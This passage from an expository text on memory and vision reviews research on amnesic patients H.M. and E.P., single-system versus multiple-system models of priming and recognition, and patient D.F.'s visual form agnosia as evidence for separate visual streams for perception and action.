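H.M. did show priming with the newer words on a different test. He read a list of words and then tried to identify the same words, mixed with others, as they flashed on the screen. The experimenters set the length of the flash so that he could read about half the words. He identified more of the words he had just seen than of the others, and this advantage was as large for the newer words as for the older ones.

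| H.M.'s priming | Words in use before 1953 | Words in use after 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing three-letter stems | normal | none |
| Identifying flashed words | present | present, equally large |

The two tests may have differed in difficulty, because H.M. could identify many flashed words without having studied them but would rarely complete a stem with a word he did not know. Postle and Corkin therefore ran another experiment, matching his baseline for flashed words to his low baseline for stems. He still showed priming with the newer words.

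Postle and Corkin conclude that the two tests rely on different mechanisms. Stem completion depends on finding a word in one's vocabulary, while identifying a briefly flashed word depends on changes in the visual system before the person has found the word. Gabrieli, Milberg and colleagues (1990), in *Intact priming of patterns despite impaired memory*, had already found that some kinds of priming did not require H.M. to know an item beforehand. With new visual patterns, he showed as much priming as healthy people, although he was poor at recognising the patterns.

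The stem results also mean that losing declarative memory can affect performance on an indirect test. H.M.'s amnesia had kept him from learning new vocabulary, so decades later he showed no priming for those words, even though he was not asked to remember anything during the test.

### When healthy people use recollection

Even when told to say the first word that comes to mind, healthy people may notice that their answers come from the earlier list and start deliberately trying to remember words from it. Their scores would then combine priming with recollection, and patients with normal priming would look impaired by comparison.

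Milner and colleagues raised this possibility in 1968, after giving H.M. the incomplete-pictures test. It consists of 20 drawings of objects and animals, each in five versions from a sketchy outline to a complete picture. The examiner showed the sketchiest versions of all 20, for about a second each, and H.M. said at once what he thought each one might be. The examiner then showed the next clearest versions in a different order, and continued this way until H.M. had identified all 20. An hour later, without warning, he did the whole test again.

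H.M. made 21 errors the first time and 11 the second, a reduction of 48 percent, though he did not remember having taken the test. Ten healthy men of about his age averaged 25.5 errors the first time and a reduction of 77.6 percent. The smallest reduction among them was 52 percent, slightly more than H.M.'s. His low number of errors at the start does not explain his smaller improvement, because he also improved considerably less than the four men whose first scores were closest to his.

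Milner and colleagues point out that the test may have been a different task for the healthy men, who, unlike H.M., could remember many of the names from an hour earlier and try them on the sketchy outlines. Nobody knew whether the men would have done better than H.M. without remembering the names, so the result shows that he learned something but leaves open whether his perceptual learning was weaker than theirs.

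Later experimenters looked for tests in which recollection would be of little use. In *Intact and long-lasting repetition priming in amnesia* (1992), amnesic patients and controls named pictures as quickly as they could, and later named the same pictures mixed with new ones. Searching memory for an earlier picture would probably take longer than naming the one on the screen. The patients named pictures they had seen once faster than new ones. This advantage was as large as that of the controls and lasted at least seven days, although the patients' recognition of the pictures was severely impaired.

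An earlier encounter can also make people slower on a test. In an experiment from *Implicit memory for novel conceptual associations in amnesia*, people judged whether two words were related in meaning. They took longer to judge unrelated words that they had previously seen together than unrelated words in new pairings, presumably because seeing the words together had made them seem connected. Amnesic patients showed the normal slowing. Someone deliberately using their memory of the pairs would have had no reason to slow down.

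On a different test in the same work, the controls showed priming for the new pairings and the patients did not. The experimenters checked whether the controls had used explicit memory and concluded that this did not explain the difference, so the patients had a real deficit in priming. Amnesia can therefore impair some of what indirect tests measure, and forming a new link between two ideas seems to be one of the harder tasks for patients.

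Researchers can also check for recollection by telling some people to use it, as Richardson-Klavehn and colleagues did. The instruction removed the crossed pattern in the results, but it should have changed nothing if their other students had already been using recollection. Another check is to test patients with impaired memory. *Intact conceptual priming in the absence of declarative memory* (2004) tested five such patients five minutes after they had studied a list. In one task, they said the first word that "canvas" brought to mind after having studied "tent". All five showed fully intact priming. If healthy people's scores on this test depended much on recollection, patients who lacked it should have scored lower.

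### When a poor baseline helps the patient

Other critics argued that the comparison overstates the patients' priming. Terry Jernigan and Arne Ostergaard published this objection in 1993, using the test with flashed words. A patient who is slow to identify words has more room to improve when a word is repeated, and the improvement counts as priming. A deficit in reading could therefore mask a real deficit in priming.

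Their evidence came from brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, Huntington's disease or amnesia. Across the groups, damage around the hippocampus was associated with lower priming scores, and damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, was associated with higher ones. The two effects were about equally large, so they cancelled out unless the analysis included both. *When Alcoholism Affects Memory Functions* (1995) applies the argument to alcoholic patients, who may have damage in both places. On this view, their priming looks normal largely because the healthy people's scores are misleadingly low, and no separate memory mechanism is needed to explain it.

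The premise is reasonable, since Soler and colleagues found more priming for stems that people rarely completed with the right word at baseline. This baseline rate was the only word property they examined that significantly predicted priming. But their result concerns a difference between easy and hard stems, and the objection requires a difference between patients and healthy people.

In *Perceptual Thresholds and Priming in Amnesia*, Hamann, Squire and Schacter (1995) looked for that difference. Earlier experiments had usually measured the baseline at a single level of difficulty, which might not reveal a deficit. Hamann and colleagues varied the length of the flash so that accuracy ranged from almost nothing to almost perfect. They tested 11 amnesic patients, six with Korsakoff's syndrome and five with amnesia from other causes, and 11 healthy people of similar age and education.

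In the first experiment, very small words appeared on the screen for 33 to 116 milliseconds. All six Korsakoff patients were severely impaired, and only one could consistently read any of the words. Of the five patients without Korsakoff's syndrome, one could not focus at the required distance. The other four read about as many words as the healthy people did, but a comparison with so few patients could have missed a modest deficit.

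With larger print, the Korsakoff patients' difficulty disappeared, and all the patients had normal baselines across the range of flash lengths. Hamann and colleagues then measured priming with the larger print, and it was also normal. This is good evidence against Jernigan and Ostergaard's explanation that a poor baseline inflates priming scores, because these patients' baselines were normal. Jernigan and Ostergaard had also inferred the hidden deficit from a combined group of patients with several diseases, and had not shown it among the amnesic patients alone.

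The effect of small print still matters for interpreting older experiments, because many early priming experiments relied heavily on Korsakoff patients, who were the easiest amnesic patients for researchers to find. If Hamann and colleagues had tested only Korsakoff patients, and only with tiny words, they would have concluded that amnesia impairs word identification.

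## E.P. learns a habit he cannot describe

Reading a word once is enough to affect how a person later completes its stem, but other kinds of learning take weeks. In one standard experiment, a monkey sees 20 pairs of objects once a day, and food is always under the same object of each pair. Monkeys with damage to the medial temporal lobe learn to pick the right objects over several days, as fast as healthy monkeys. The neuroscientist Mortimer Mishkin called this habit learning, in which repeated reward slowly builds an automatic connection between a stimulus and a response. Amnesic people should have been able to learn such tasks too, but *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task* (Hood, Postle and Corkin, 1999) lists several versions on which amnesic people did worse than healthy people.

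In 2005, Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire showed that two profoundly amnesic men could learn the task given enough time. Encephalitis had left both men, E.P. and G.P., with large medial temporal lobe lesions and no capacity for new declarative memory. The task used eight pairs of objects, with the same object in each pair always correct, and each session had 40 choices. Healthy people learn all eight pairs in one or two sessions. E.P. had 36 sessions over 18 weeks, and G.P. had 28 over 14 weeks. By the end, both men chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

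At the start of each session, neither man could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. When asked how he knew which object to choose, E.P. pointed to his head and said that it was in there somehow and that his hand went for it. The result surprised Squire, who told BioEd Online (*Humans learn without explicit thought*) that he and his colleagues had expected people's efforts to use declarative memory to dominate their performance.

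### Sorting the same sixteen objects

Bayley, Frascino and Squire then put all 16 objects in front of each man and asked him to sort them into correct and incorrect ones. Someone who remembers that the sponge is correct, for example, can put it in the right group whatever is next to it. E.P. and G.P. could not sort the objects, although they had learned to reliably choose the correct one when the same objects were shown in pairs.

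The men had learned something, because guessing would not have made them right nine times in ten for session after session. But they could use that knowledge only in the format in which they had acquired it. One possible reason is that they had learned a response to each pair as a whole, such as reaching for the sponge when it is beside the toy boat, and the sponge alone did not trigger the response. Another is that sorting required them to search their memory deliberately, which they could not do. Either would explain why the knowledge was so inflexible, but the collapse does not show which is right. An examiner who used only the sorting test would have concluded that E.P. had learned nothing in 18 weeks.

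### Why H.M. failed

Hood and colleagues had tried to teach H.M. a similar task several years earlier, when he was 69. They used ten pairs of household objects, with a dime hidden under the correct object of each pair. In the first experiment, he saw every pair six times a day for six days and pointed to his choice. He was right 60 percent of the time on the first day and 50 percent on the last. Healthy volunteers improved from 47 to 90 percent in one day.

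Four months later, H.M. had to reach for the object and move it, as monkeys do. He improved from 42 to 62 percent over six days, a small but statistically significant gain. In a third experiment, six months later, he again did not learn the task in seven days, and neither did P.N., the other amnesic patient from the stem-completion experiment. Hood and colleagues concluded that people could not learn the task by habit.

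E.P. and G.P. proved that conclusion wrong, and the difference is most likely due to practice. H.M. saw each pair 36 times in the first two experiments and 42 times in the third, while E.P. saw each of his pairs 180 times. Hood and colleagues cite three studies in which monkeys with medial temporal damage saw the pairs repeatedly each day and needed between about 900 and 1,400 trials to learn the task. H.M. had at most 420 trials in any one experiment, while E.P. had 1,440.

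The design may also have worked against H.M. Before each experiment, he chose once from every pair, and the experimenters made the other object the correct one to cancel any existing preference. They used the same pairs each time and weren't worried about earlier learning carrying over, because he remembered nothing from one visit to the next. But a habit can persist without any memory of the visit. If H.M. had formed a habit of choosing the sponge, he would probably have chosen it in the next preliminary round, which would have made it the wrong answer from then on. This is unlikely to explain much of his failure, since he had learned so little to begin with, but it would have hidden the kind of learning the experiment was meant to detect.

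H.M. also kept trying to work out the answer. In the third experiment, his most common strategy was to choose the more useful object, and he stuck to it even when the experimenters repeatedly encouraged him to follow his gut feeling. Such reasoning could override a weak habit, but Hood and colleagues doubt that it did, because he was no better when he reported no strategy, and P.N., who simply guessed, did not learn either.

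H.M. did better when asked directly about the objects. After the third experiment, he saw each object next to a similar one, such as a red toothbrush next to a green one, and had to say which he had seen before. He had scored 55 percent before the experiment. Afterwards he scored 65, 75, 90 and 90 percent on four successive attempts, without anyone telling him whether he was right. P.N. stayed at chance. H.M. could recognise many of the objects without knowing which of them hid a dime, so a direct test can sometimes reveal a memory that an indirect test misses.

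### The Tower of Hanoi and the weather

For years, the Tower of Hanoi was a standard example of a skill that amnesia spares. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Five discs require at least 31 moves. In 1981, Neal Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported that H.M. had learned the puzzle, which suggested that amnesic patients could acquire mental skills as well as motor ones.

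Other researchers got inconsistent results. In 2001, Jing Xu and Corkin found that H.M. and another severely amnesic patient could not learn the puzzle. Winter, Broman and colleagues (2001), in *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia*, also questioned what kind of learning the puzzle involves, using the case of M.S., whose amnesia came from hippocampal damage. One reason for doubt is that improvement can come partly from declarative memory, since healthy people can remember facts that help them. With five discs, for example, the smallest disc should go first to the peg where the stack will end up. Remembering this from the last attempt prevents a bad start, but a person with amnesia has to work it out again.

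To exclude declarative memory, researchers need a task in which it is of little use. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck (1994) tried to design one in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*. In the weather prediction version, a person sees one or more of four cards, predicts sun or rain, and then learns whether the prediction was right. The cards are only loosely related to the weather. If a card goes with rain three times in four, somebody who remembers that it was sunny the last time the card appeared will be misled. The best way to learn is to build up a sense of the odds over many trials.

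Amnesic patients and healthy people improved at the same rate, from 50 percent correct to about 65 percent. With more than about 50 trials, however, the healthy people did better, which Knowlton and colleagues attribute to declarative memory. Price's later paper, *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes*, describes accumulating evidence that people also learn the task explicitly. In another experiment, patients whose hippocampus was damaged by a lack of oxygen did worse than healthy people from early on, never caught up, and relied more on simple strategies.

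Healthy people learned the eight pairs in E.P.'s task many times faster than he did because they could memorise the answers. In the early trials of weather prediction, memorising helped little, and the patients kept up with healthy people. An amnesic patient therefore looks more impaired on tasks where declarative memory gives the comparison group a greater advantage.

Weather prediction also provided one of the main arguments for separate systems. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire gave the task to amnesic patients and to people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum. The amnesic patients learned to predict the weather but remembered little about the training. The Parkinson's patients showed the opposite pattern. Knowlton and her colleagues concluded that the regions damaged in the two groups support separate learning systems that work in parallel. Like the mirror-reading results,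 this is a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test.

### What it takes to show that someone does not know

E.P. could not describe the task, but he may still have been aware of what he had learned when he chose an object. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets out two requirements for concluding that somebody has learned something unconsciously.

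Shanks and St. John's "Information Criterion" requires the awareness test to cover the knowledge that improves performance. If people get better by learning one thing and the experimenter asks them about another, they will seem unaware of what they learned. The "Sensitivity Criterion" requires the awareness test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. If it is less sensitive than the performance test, a person can do well on the performance test and badly on the awareness test while using the same conscious knowledge for both. It is hard to prove that any test detects everything a person consciously knows, so Shanks and St. John suggest making the two tests as alike as possible and changing only the instructions.

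A 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues shows how easily a study can fail both requirements. People pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The trials came in groups of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. After thousands of trials, people responded faster to the seventh target, and they slowed down when the rule changed. None of them could state the rule or even say which four trials mattered.

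But participants did not need the whole rule to get faster. If the target was in the top-left quarter on trial 6, for example, it might be twice as likely to be in one pair of quarters on trial 7 as in the other. Somebody who noticed only this could look in the correct pair two times out of three, instead of one time out of two. Lewicki and colleagues would have counted that person as unaware, because they asked for a full sequence of positions. They also asked after the task, when the screen, the keys and the rhythm of responding could no longer jog people's memories.

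Asking people about their awareness during the task is also a problem, because the questions can increase it. In a conditioning experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, people seemed to be aware of 18 percent of the relationships between stimuli when the experimenters tested them only afterwards. The figure rose to 77 percent when the experimenters also asked about awareness during learning, because the questions had drawn people's attention to the relationships.

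More convincing evidence would be a change that helps one kind of learning and hurts the other. Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent seemed to have found one in 1988. They asked participants to make a simulated person on a computer friendly by choosing attitudes from a 12-point scale, from very unfriendly to loving. In the easy version, the simulated person's attitude was the participant's attitude minus 2, plus a random number from −1 to 1. In the hard version, the simulated person responded to the attitude the participant had chosen on the previous turn. Participants could explain the easy rule but not the hard one. When the rule changed, relearning suffered more in the easy version if participants had to generate random letters or digits at the same time, and more in the hard version if they did not. Robin Green and David Shanks could not replicate the result. Shanks and St. John knew of no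 other study that had come as close, and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

They treat most of the evidence from amnesia as irrelevant to this question. A patient may forget the training and still consciously know what it taught him, just as most people know that Paris is in France but not when they learned it. To show unconscious learning, an experimenter has to establish that the patient has forgotten the training and is also unaware of the relationship it taught him.

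This is a fair objection to part of the case for E.P. At the start of each session, with no objects in view, he could not say anything about them. Describing absent objects is much harder than choosing between two objects on a table, so this test fails the Sensitivity Criterion. The sorting test is closer to the choice task because the objects were in view. But it tested his knowledge of single objects, so if he had learned only how to respond to pairs, it fails the Information Criterion. A better test would show him one of the usual pairs and ask which object was correct and how sure he was. If he chose correctly while insisting that he was guessing, the case for unconscious knowledge would be strong.

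E.P.'s learning is still important despite the objection. Many amnesic patients have some declarative memory left, which could explain modest success on a learning task. Squire and his colleagues could detect none in E.P., yet he learned all eight pairs.

### One memory signal and two noisy tests

Shanks later helped to develop a mathematical model in which recognition and priming depend on the same memory. In this model, described in *A unitary signal-detection model of implicit and explicit memory* (Berry, Shanks and Henson, 2008), any test result reflects both memory and noise, meaning influences unrelated to memory, such as a lapse of attention. If the priming test is noisier than the recognition test, a fall in memory will be obvious in recognition and hard to see in priming. *Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency* (Berry, Shanks and colleagues, 2012) compares this model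 with rivals that have two memory signals.

Berry, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*, tested the model on 24 people with Korsakoff's syndrome and 24 healthy people. Everyone looked at photographs of 40 objects and judged whether each was bigger than a shoebox. They later saw these photographs and 40 new ones in fragments. Level 1 showed about 8 percent of the picture. Each key press revealed more, up to the whole picture at level 10, and people stopped when they could name the object. They then said whether they had seen the picture in the first part of the experiment. Priming is how many levels earlier people identified old pictures than new ones.

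In the model, every picture has a memory strength, *f*, which varies randomly from picture to picture. Its average is 0 for new pictures and μ for old ones. Two equations turn the strength into behaviour:

- Recognition: *J* = *f* + *e*ᵣ. The person calls the picture old if *J* is greater than a threshold, *C*.
- Identification: *L* = *b* − *s* × *f* + *e*ₚ. *L* is the level at which the person names the picture, *b* is the average level for new pictures, and *s* is how much each unit of strength helps.

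The terms *e*ᵣ and *e*ₚ are separate random noise with an average of 0. The expected priming effect is therefore *s* × μ.

Suppose that *b* is 6.5, *s* is 0.7 and *C* is 0.7, and that a patient sees an old picture of a guitar with a strength of 1.0. The recognition noise is −0.5 and the identification noise is 0. Then *J* is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the patient says the guitar is new. But *L* is 6.5 − 0.7 = 5.8, so the patient names it sooner than an average new picture. The model has only one memory of the guitar, but the result looks like unconscious memory because noise pushed *J* below the threshold for recognition.

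Berry and colleagues estimated the values separately for the two groups. The last three rows of the table follow from the equations.

| | Korsakoff patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of old pictures, μ | 0.69 | 2.48 |
| Threshold, *C* | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| Help from each unit of strength, *s* | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Old pictures called old | 50 percent | 85 percent |
| New pictures called old | 25 percent | 7 percent |
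| Expected priming, *s* × μ | 0.47 levels | 0.77 levels |

The difference in recognition is very large, but the difference in priming is only 0.3 of a level, and noise typically shifts the identification of a single picture by about two levels in either direction. A small experiment could easily miss such a difference, and priming would then appear normal. Priming scores are also less consistent than recognition scores. When Berry and colleagues compared each person's odd and even trials, the correlation was 0.91 for recognition and 0.56 for priming. Priming also seems to survive in old age, but *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory* argues that it does decline slightly and that most studies have too little statistical power to detect the decline.

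The model made three predictions that the data could have contradicted. Patients with weaker recognition should also show weaker priming. People should identify pictures sooner if they later call them old, whether or not the pictures are old. Priming should be smaller for the pictures people call new than for all the pictures together. The patients' results agreed with all three predictions. Measured priming was 0.35 of a level in the patients and 0.68 in the healthy people.

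The support is weaker than this suggests. The difference in priming was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It was not significant even on that test when the analysis excluded people who had never made one of the four possible kinds of recognition response. The healthy people's results were in the direction of the other two predictions but were not reliable. The estimates in the table also imply that each unit of memory strength increases priming more than twice as much in the patients as in the healthy people. If *s* were 0.31 in both groups, the patients' expected priming would be only 0.21 of a level. The model therefore accounts for their priming partly through this larger effect, and it isn't obvious why amnesia should produce it.

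Berry and colleagues also fitted two models with separate signals for recognition and priming. The model with completely independent signals fitted worse than the single-signal model. The model that allowed the signals to be correlated fitted each group's pooled data about as well as the single-signal model, but it fitted best when the correlation was perfect, which makes the two models almost the same. On data from individuals, the single-signal model fitted better after a penalty for the other model's extra parameter. The results are therefore evidence against fully independent memories for recognition and priming, but weaker evidence against two memories that usually rise and fall together.

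### What defenders of separate systems can reply

E.P. is the most difficult case for the single-signal model because he showed normal priming but had no recognition memory. In the equations, no recognition means that μ is 0, so the expected priming is also 0. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that such patients are a particular challenge, and in 2008 they came close to reproducing the pattern by assuming that amnesia makes both memory strength and the threshold more variable, which pushes recognition towards chance and leaves some priming. Three patients in the 2014 experiment also showed priming with recognition at or near chance. The single-signal model predicted more recognition and less priming than these patients had, though the results did not clearly favour any of the models.

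Defenders of separate systems can also explain the Korsakoff patients' weaker priming by arguing that recollection may have raised the healthy people's scores, as it may have done on the incomplete-pictures test. Berry and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people saw no fragments in the first part of the experiment and so could not have learned which fragment went with which name. They also cite an experiment in which healthy people knew in advance whether the next picture would be old. This should have made deliberate remembering easier, but their priming did not increase. That is reasonable evidence, although these people had much better memories than the patients.

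Another reply is to stop using awareness to classify E.P.'s learning. Reber (2013) describes two research traditions that developed in parallel, one on learning that does not depend on the medial temporal lobe and the other on learning without awareness. The two kinds of learning largely overlap, but not perfectly. Much of the controversy comes from defining a kind of memory by the absence of awareness, which nobody can prove. If researchers define it by the brain regions it needs, E.P.'s learning qualifies whatever he was aware of, because he learned the pairs with very little of his medial temporal lobe intact.

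The anatomical definition also has exceptions. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage* cites earlier studies in which medial temporal damage impaired the implicit learning of sequences where each event depends on the two before it. Priming and conscious memory are also linked in ways one would not expect if they were separate systems. Lange and Berry (2021), in *Explaining the association between repetition priming and source memory*, found that people show more priming for items when they can correctly say where or how they studied them. This held even when the experimenters did not let them judge whether they recognised the items.

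The mathematics of Berry and colleagues' model of recognition and priming can also be applied to E.P.'s objects, although the model doesn't cover habits. If each object had a single memory strength and E.P. chose the stronger one in each pair, the correct objects would have to be stronger by about 1.8 standard deviations on average for him to be right nine times in ten. Sorting is somewhat harder because he would have to compare each object with a threshold instead of with its partner, but he should still have sorted about 82 percent of the objects correctly, or 13 out of 16. He and G.P. did far worse. Extra noise in the sorting test might explain some of the shortfall, but a simpler explanation is that they had never learned which single objects were correct, only what to do when they saw a particular pair.

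## D.F. posts a card through a slot whose angle she cannot report

E.P. could pick the right object from a familiar pair but could say nothing about what he had learned. D.F. can also do something she cannot report, but her case does not depend on memory. She adjusts her reach to the shape of an object that is in front of her the whole time, but she cannot say what that shape is.

### The accident

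In 1988, a few days after her 34th birthday, D.F. was showering in a cottage in northern Italy when carbon monoxide from a water heater with a faulty vent built up in the bathroom and she passed out. Her partner found her before she stopped breathing. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner recount in *Unconscious Vision* that she regained consciousness about 24 hours later and at first could see only light and dark. Goodale is a neuroscientist at Western University in Canada. Milner (not Brenda Milner, who tested H.M.) was then a psychologist at the University of St Andrews in Scotland.

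D.F.'s vision partly improved over the next few days. She could tell an object's colour and material, but not what the object was. She recognised her partner only when he wore a pullover of a familiar colour. Once, she could see the fine hairs on her mother's hand but could not tell that it was a hand.

Some months later she visited Scotland, and Milner tested her at St Andrews. She could not tell a square from a triangle or identify letters or digits. But *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* (Milner, Perrett and colleagues, 1991) reports that she could still read many whole words.

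Milner and Goodale had to rule out simpler explanations, such as poor eyesight. Goodale and Humphrey (1998) report in *The objects of action and perception* that D.F. could detect spots of light at least 30 degrees from the centre of her gaze. She could detect faint patterns of fine stripes as well as other people, and was moderately worse with broader ones, but she could not say which way the stripes ran. She also could not identify shapes, whether they stood out from their background by brightness, colour, movement or depth.

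D.F. had lost the ability to see form, but she still remembered what things look like. Her copies of line drawings bore little resemblance to the originals, yet when she drew the same objects from memory, other people could recognise them. She could not recognise these drawings herself when she saw them later. She had no trouble identifying objects by touch or people by their voices, so her difficulty was not with names or meanings.

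### The pencil and the slot

The first sign that D.F. could still use visual form came by accident. To show a colleague how severe her condition was, Milner and Goodale held up a pencil at different angles and asked her whether it was vertical, horizontal or diagonal. She knew that it was yellow, but her guesses about its angle were no better than chance. Then she asked to see it and reached out to take it, and her hand matched the pencil's angle before she touched it. The same thing happened when they tried another angle.

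To test D.F. under more controlled conditions than a hand-held pencil allowed, the experimenters built an upright disc with a large slot that they could set at any angle. D.F. first tried to describe the angle, but her answers had little or no relation to it. Then, starting with her hand an arm's length away, she put either her hand or a card through the slot without difficulty.

Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, adds that video recordings showed D.F.'s hand beginning to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position. If she had pushed the card straight forward and turned it only when it hit the disc, as some patients with parietal lobe damage do, she could have found the angle by touch. Because her hand began to turn before the card touched anything, she must have got the angle through vision.

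### Turning the card without reaching

A weakness of the verbal test is that D.F. may have seen the angle of the slot correctly but been unable to put it into words. Words for angles are also crude, since "diagonal" covers everything between upright and level.

In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) had D.F. report the slot's angle without words. She held the card and, keeping her arm still, turned it until she thought it matched the slot's angle. In a separate test she posted the card, and the experimenters measured its angle just before it entered the slot. The card's angles clustered around the correct one when she posted it but were close to random when she matched it. A healthy woman of the same age did well at both tasks.

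D.F.'s failure at matching means speech was not the obstacle. She answered with the same hand and card she used for posting, and the experimenters scored the same angle in both tasks. She could turn her wrist, since she did so every time she posted the card. The matching test therefore comes close to meeting Shanks and St. John's Sensitivity Criterion.

The two tasks still differ, because D.F. acts on the slot itself when she posts the card but has to reproduce its angle somewhere else when she matches it. Milner and Goodale (1998) accept in *The Visual Brain in Action* that this difference is important. They say that D.F. cannot use visual information to guide the same movement at another location, and they suggest that a displaced movement is arbitrary or symbolic, a kind that the brain's system for direct action was not built to produce. On this view, matching the angle by hand is a kind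 of report.

That interpretation assumes that people have to perceive an angle before they can copy it elsewhere. D.F. also fails when she only has to say "vertical" or "horizontal", which requires no arm or wrist movement, so that failure can't be explained by copying being a harder movement. Speaking and copying have little in common except that both depend on knowing the angle, so her failure at both is much better evidence for the interpretation than either failure alone.

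A more complicated slot shows that only limited visual information guides D.F.'s hand. Goodale, Milner and others asked her to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped opening, which they tilted 30 or 60 degrees to either side. She put it in smoothly on about half of the trials. On the others, she was almost always wrong by about 90 degrees, the angle between the two bars of the T. When she reached for a cross in another experiment, her average wrist posture was the same however the cross was turned. Milner suggests that without help from the rest of the visual system, her wrist can follow only one main line at a time. A plain slot has one such line, a T has two, and in a cross neither line dominates. So her success with the plain slot shows that she can act on an orientation, but not necessarily on a shape.

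### Blocks of equal area

In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Efron devised a set of blocks to test an earlier patient, Mr S., who, like D.F., had visual form agnosia after carbon monoxide poisoning in a shower. The blocks differ in length and width but have the same surface area, colour, texture and weight. For example, a block measuring 5 by 5 centimetres has the same area as one measuring 10 by 2.5. Somebody who cannot see shape therefore cannot tell the blocks apart by some other property, such as overall size.

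Goodale and colleagues used these blocks for three tasks. In the first, D.F. looked at two blocks and had to say whether they were the same or different, which she could not do. In the second, she looked at one block and showed its width by opening her finger and thumb. The widths she showed had no relation to the real ones and varied a great deal from trial to trial. In the third, she reached out and picked the block up.

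People open their hand while reaching for an object, such as a block. The gap between finger and thumb is widest about three quarters of the way there, and it is wider for wider objects. Researchers track markers on the fingertips, find the widest opening on each reach and plot it against the width of the block. The slope of the line is called grip scaling. A slope of 0.8 means the hand opens 0.8 centimetres wider for every extra centimetre of block width, and a slope of 0 means the block's width has no effect on how wide the hand opens.

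D.F.'s hand opened wider for wider blocks, much as other people's hands do. The experimenters measured the opening in the middle of the reach, before her fingers touched the block, so she could not have learned its width by touch on that trial. Researchers later argued at length about whether she relies on what she felt on earlier trials. She did just as well when the experimenters varied both the block's angle and its width, so she could adjust her wrist and her fingers in the same reach.

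The second task has the same purpose as matching the card. It uses the finger and thumb, as grasping does, so a difficulty with speech cannot explain why she fails. D.F. might still have been unable to show a size with her fingers, but Whitwell and colleagues describe a test that rules this out. When asked to show a width of 5 centimetres with her eyes closed, she was as accurate as healthy people. She did much worse with a real block in front of her, because she did not know how wide it was.

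Blocks have straight, parallel sides, so picking one up requires little knowledge of its outline. Later, Goodale and others gave D.F. flat, pebble-like objects with smooth, irregular outlines. To lift one securely, a person has to place finger and thumb so that the line between them passes through or near its centre of mass, and the right places depend on the whole outline. D.F. chose stable places, although she could not tell the objects apart. Her grasps are better evidence than her performance with the slot that some information about shape reaches her hand. They are hard to reconcile with her failures on the T and the cross, unless choosing where to put two fingers requires less detail than turning the wrist to fit two lines at once.

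### From "what" and "where" to perception and action

Before they arrived at the theory that made D.F. famous, Milner and colleagues proposed in their first paper on her that she had lost part of the processing that follows one of the main channels from the eye, and that an area which works out edges and simple shapes had been cut off from the areas that normally receive its output. The second proposal already implied that her brain was computing shapes without passing them on, but it did not explain what information guided her hand.

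The accepted account of the visual brain at the time came from the neuroscientist Leslie Ungerleider and from Mishkin, who also described habit learning. In 1982 they had distinguished two pathways in monkeys, both beginning in the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs down to the lower temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs up to the rear of the parietal lobe. They proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them, and psychology students learned the theory as "what" and "where".

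They had a double dissociation to support it. Monkeys with damage to the lower temporal lobe had trouble telling objects apart but could do a landmark task, in which they had to choose whichever of two covered food wells was closer to a marker. Monkeys with parietal damage could tell objects apart but had trouble with the landmark task.

D.F. does not fit this theory. The width of a block and the angle of a slot describe what an object is like, not where it is. If only the ventral stream processed them, damage there should have left her unable to use them for any purpose, including reaching.

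A discovery in monkeys suggested where the information guiding her hand came from. In the 1970s, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues had found neurons in the dorsal stream that were active when a monkey reached for a target, moved its eyes to it or followed it as it moved. These fitted the idea of a "where" pathway. Other neurons, which fired when the monkey grasped something, fitted less well. Goodale and Milner (2006), in *One brain*, recall that in December 1990, while their first two papers on D.F. were still in press, they came across a report from Hideo Sakata's group in Japan showing that many of the grasping neurons responded to the shape and size of the object. Most of them were close together at the front end of the dorsal stream.

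Goodale and Milner put the two findings together in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992). They proposed that the ventral stream has the main role in perceiving and identifying objects, and that the dorsal stream turns visual information into movements directed at those objects. Both streams process size, shape, orientation and location, but they use the information for different purposes. On this account, carbon monoxide poisoning ruined D.F.'s ventral stream but left enough of her dorsal stream to guide her hand.

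Milner and Goodale also reinterpret the older evidence, arguing that monkeys with parietal damage fail the landmark task because they do not turn their eyes and attention towards the landmark, not because they cannot perceive where it is. The same double dissociation now supports a different theory. Davies's caution about such evidence applies here, since Ungerleider and Mishkin's explanation was reasonable until someone proposed another.

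Monkeys with temporal-lobe damage provide a closer parallel to D.F. In one experiment, some of them failed to learn to tell two patterns apart after many weeks of training, yet could catch gnats flying around the room. In another, published in 1980, eight years before D.F.'s accident, monkeys with this damage oriented their fingers correctly to take food out of small slots set at different angles. This is nearly the same task as posting the card. The connections of the two streams also fit these results. Milner notes that the dorsal stream has direct pathways to structures that control the eyes and limbs, while the ventral stream has few or none and connects instead with areas involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

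Goodale and Milner give the ventral stream a role in action too. They compare the two streams to a person on Earth directing a robot on another planet. The person decides which rock to collect, and the robot works out how to pick it up. Similarly, the ventral stream would select the cup on a crowded table, and the dorsal stream would compute how far to open the hand.

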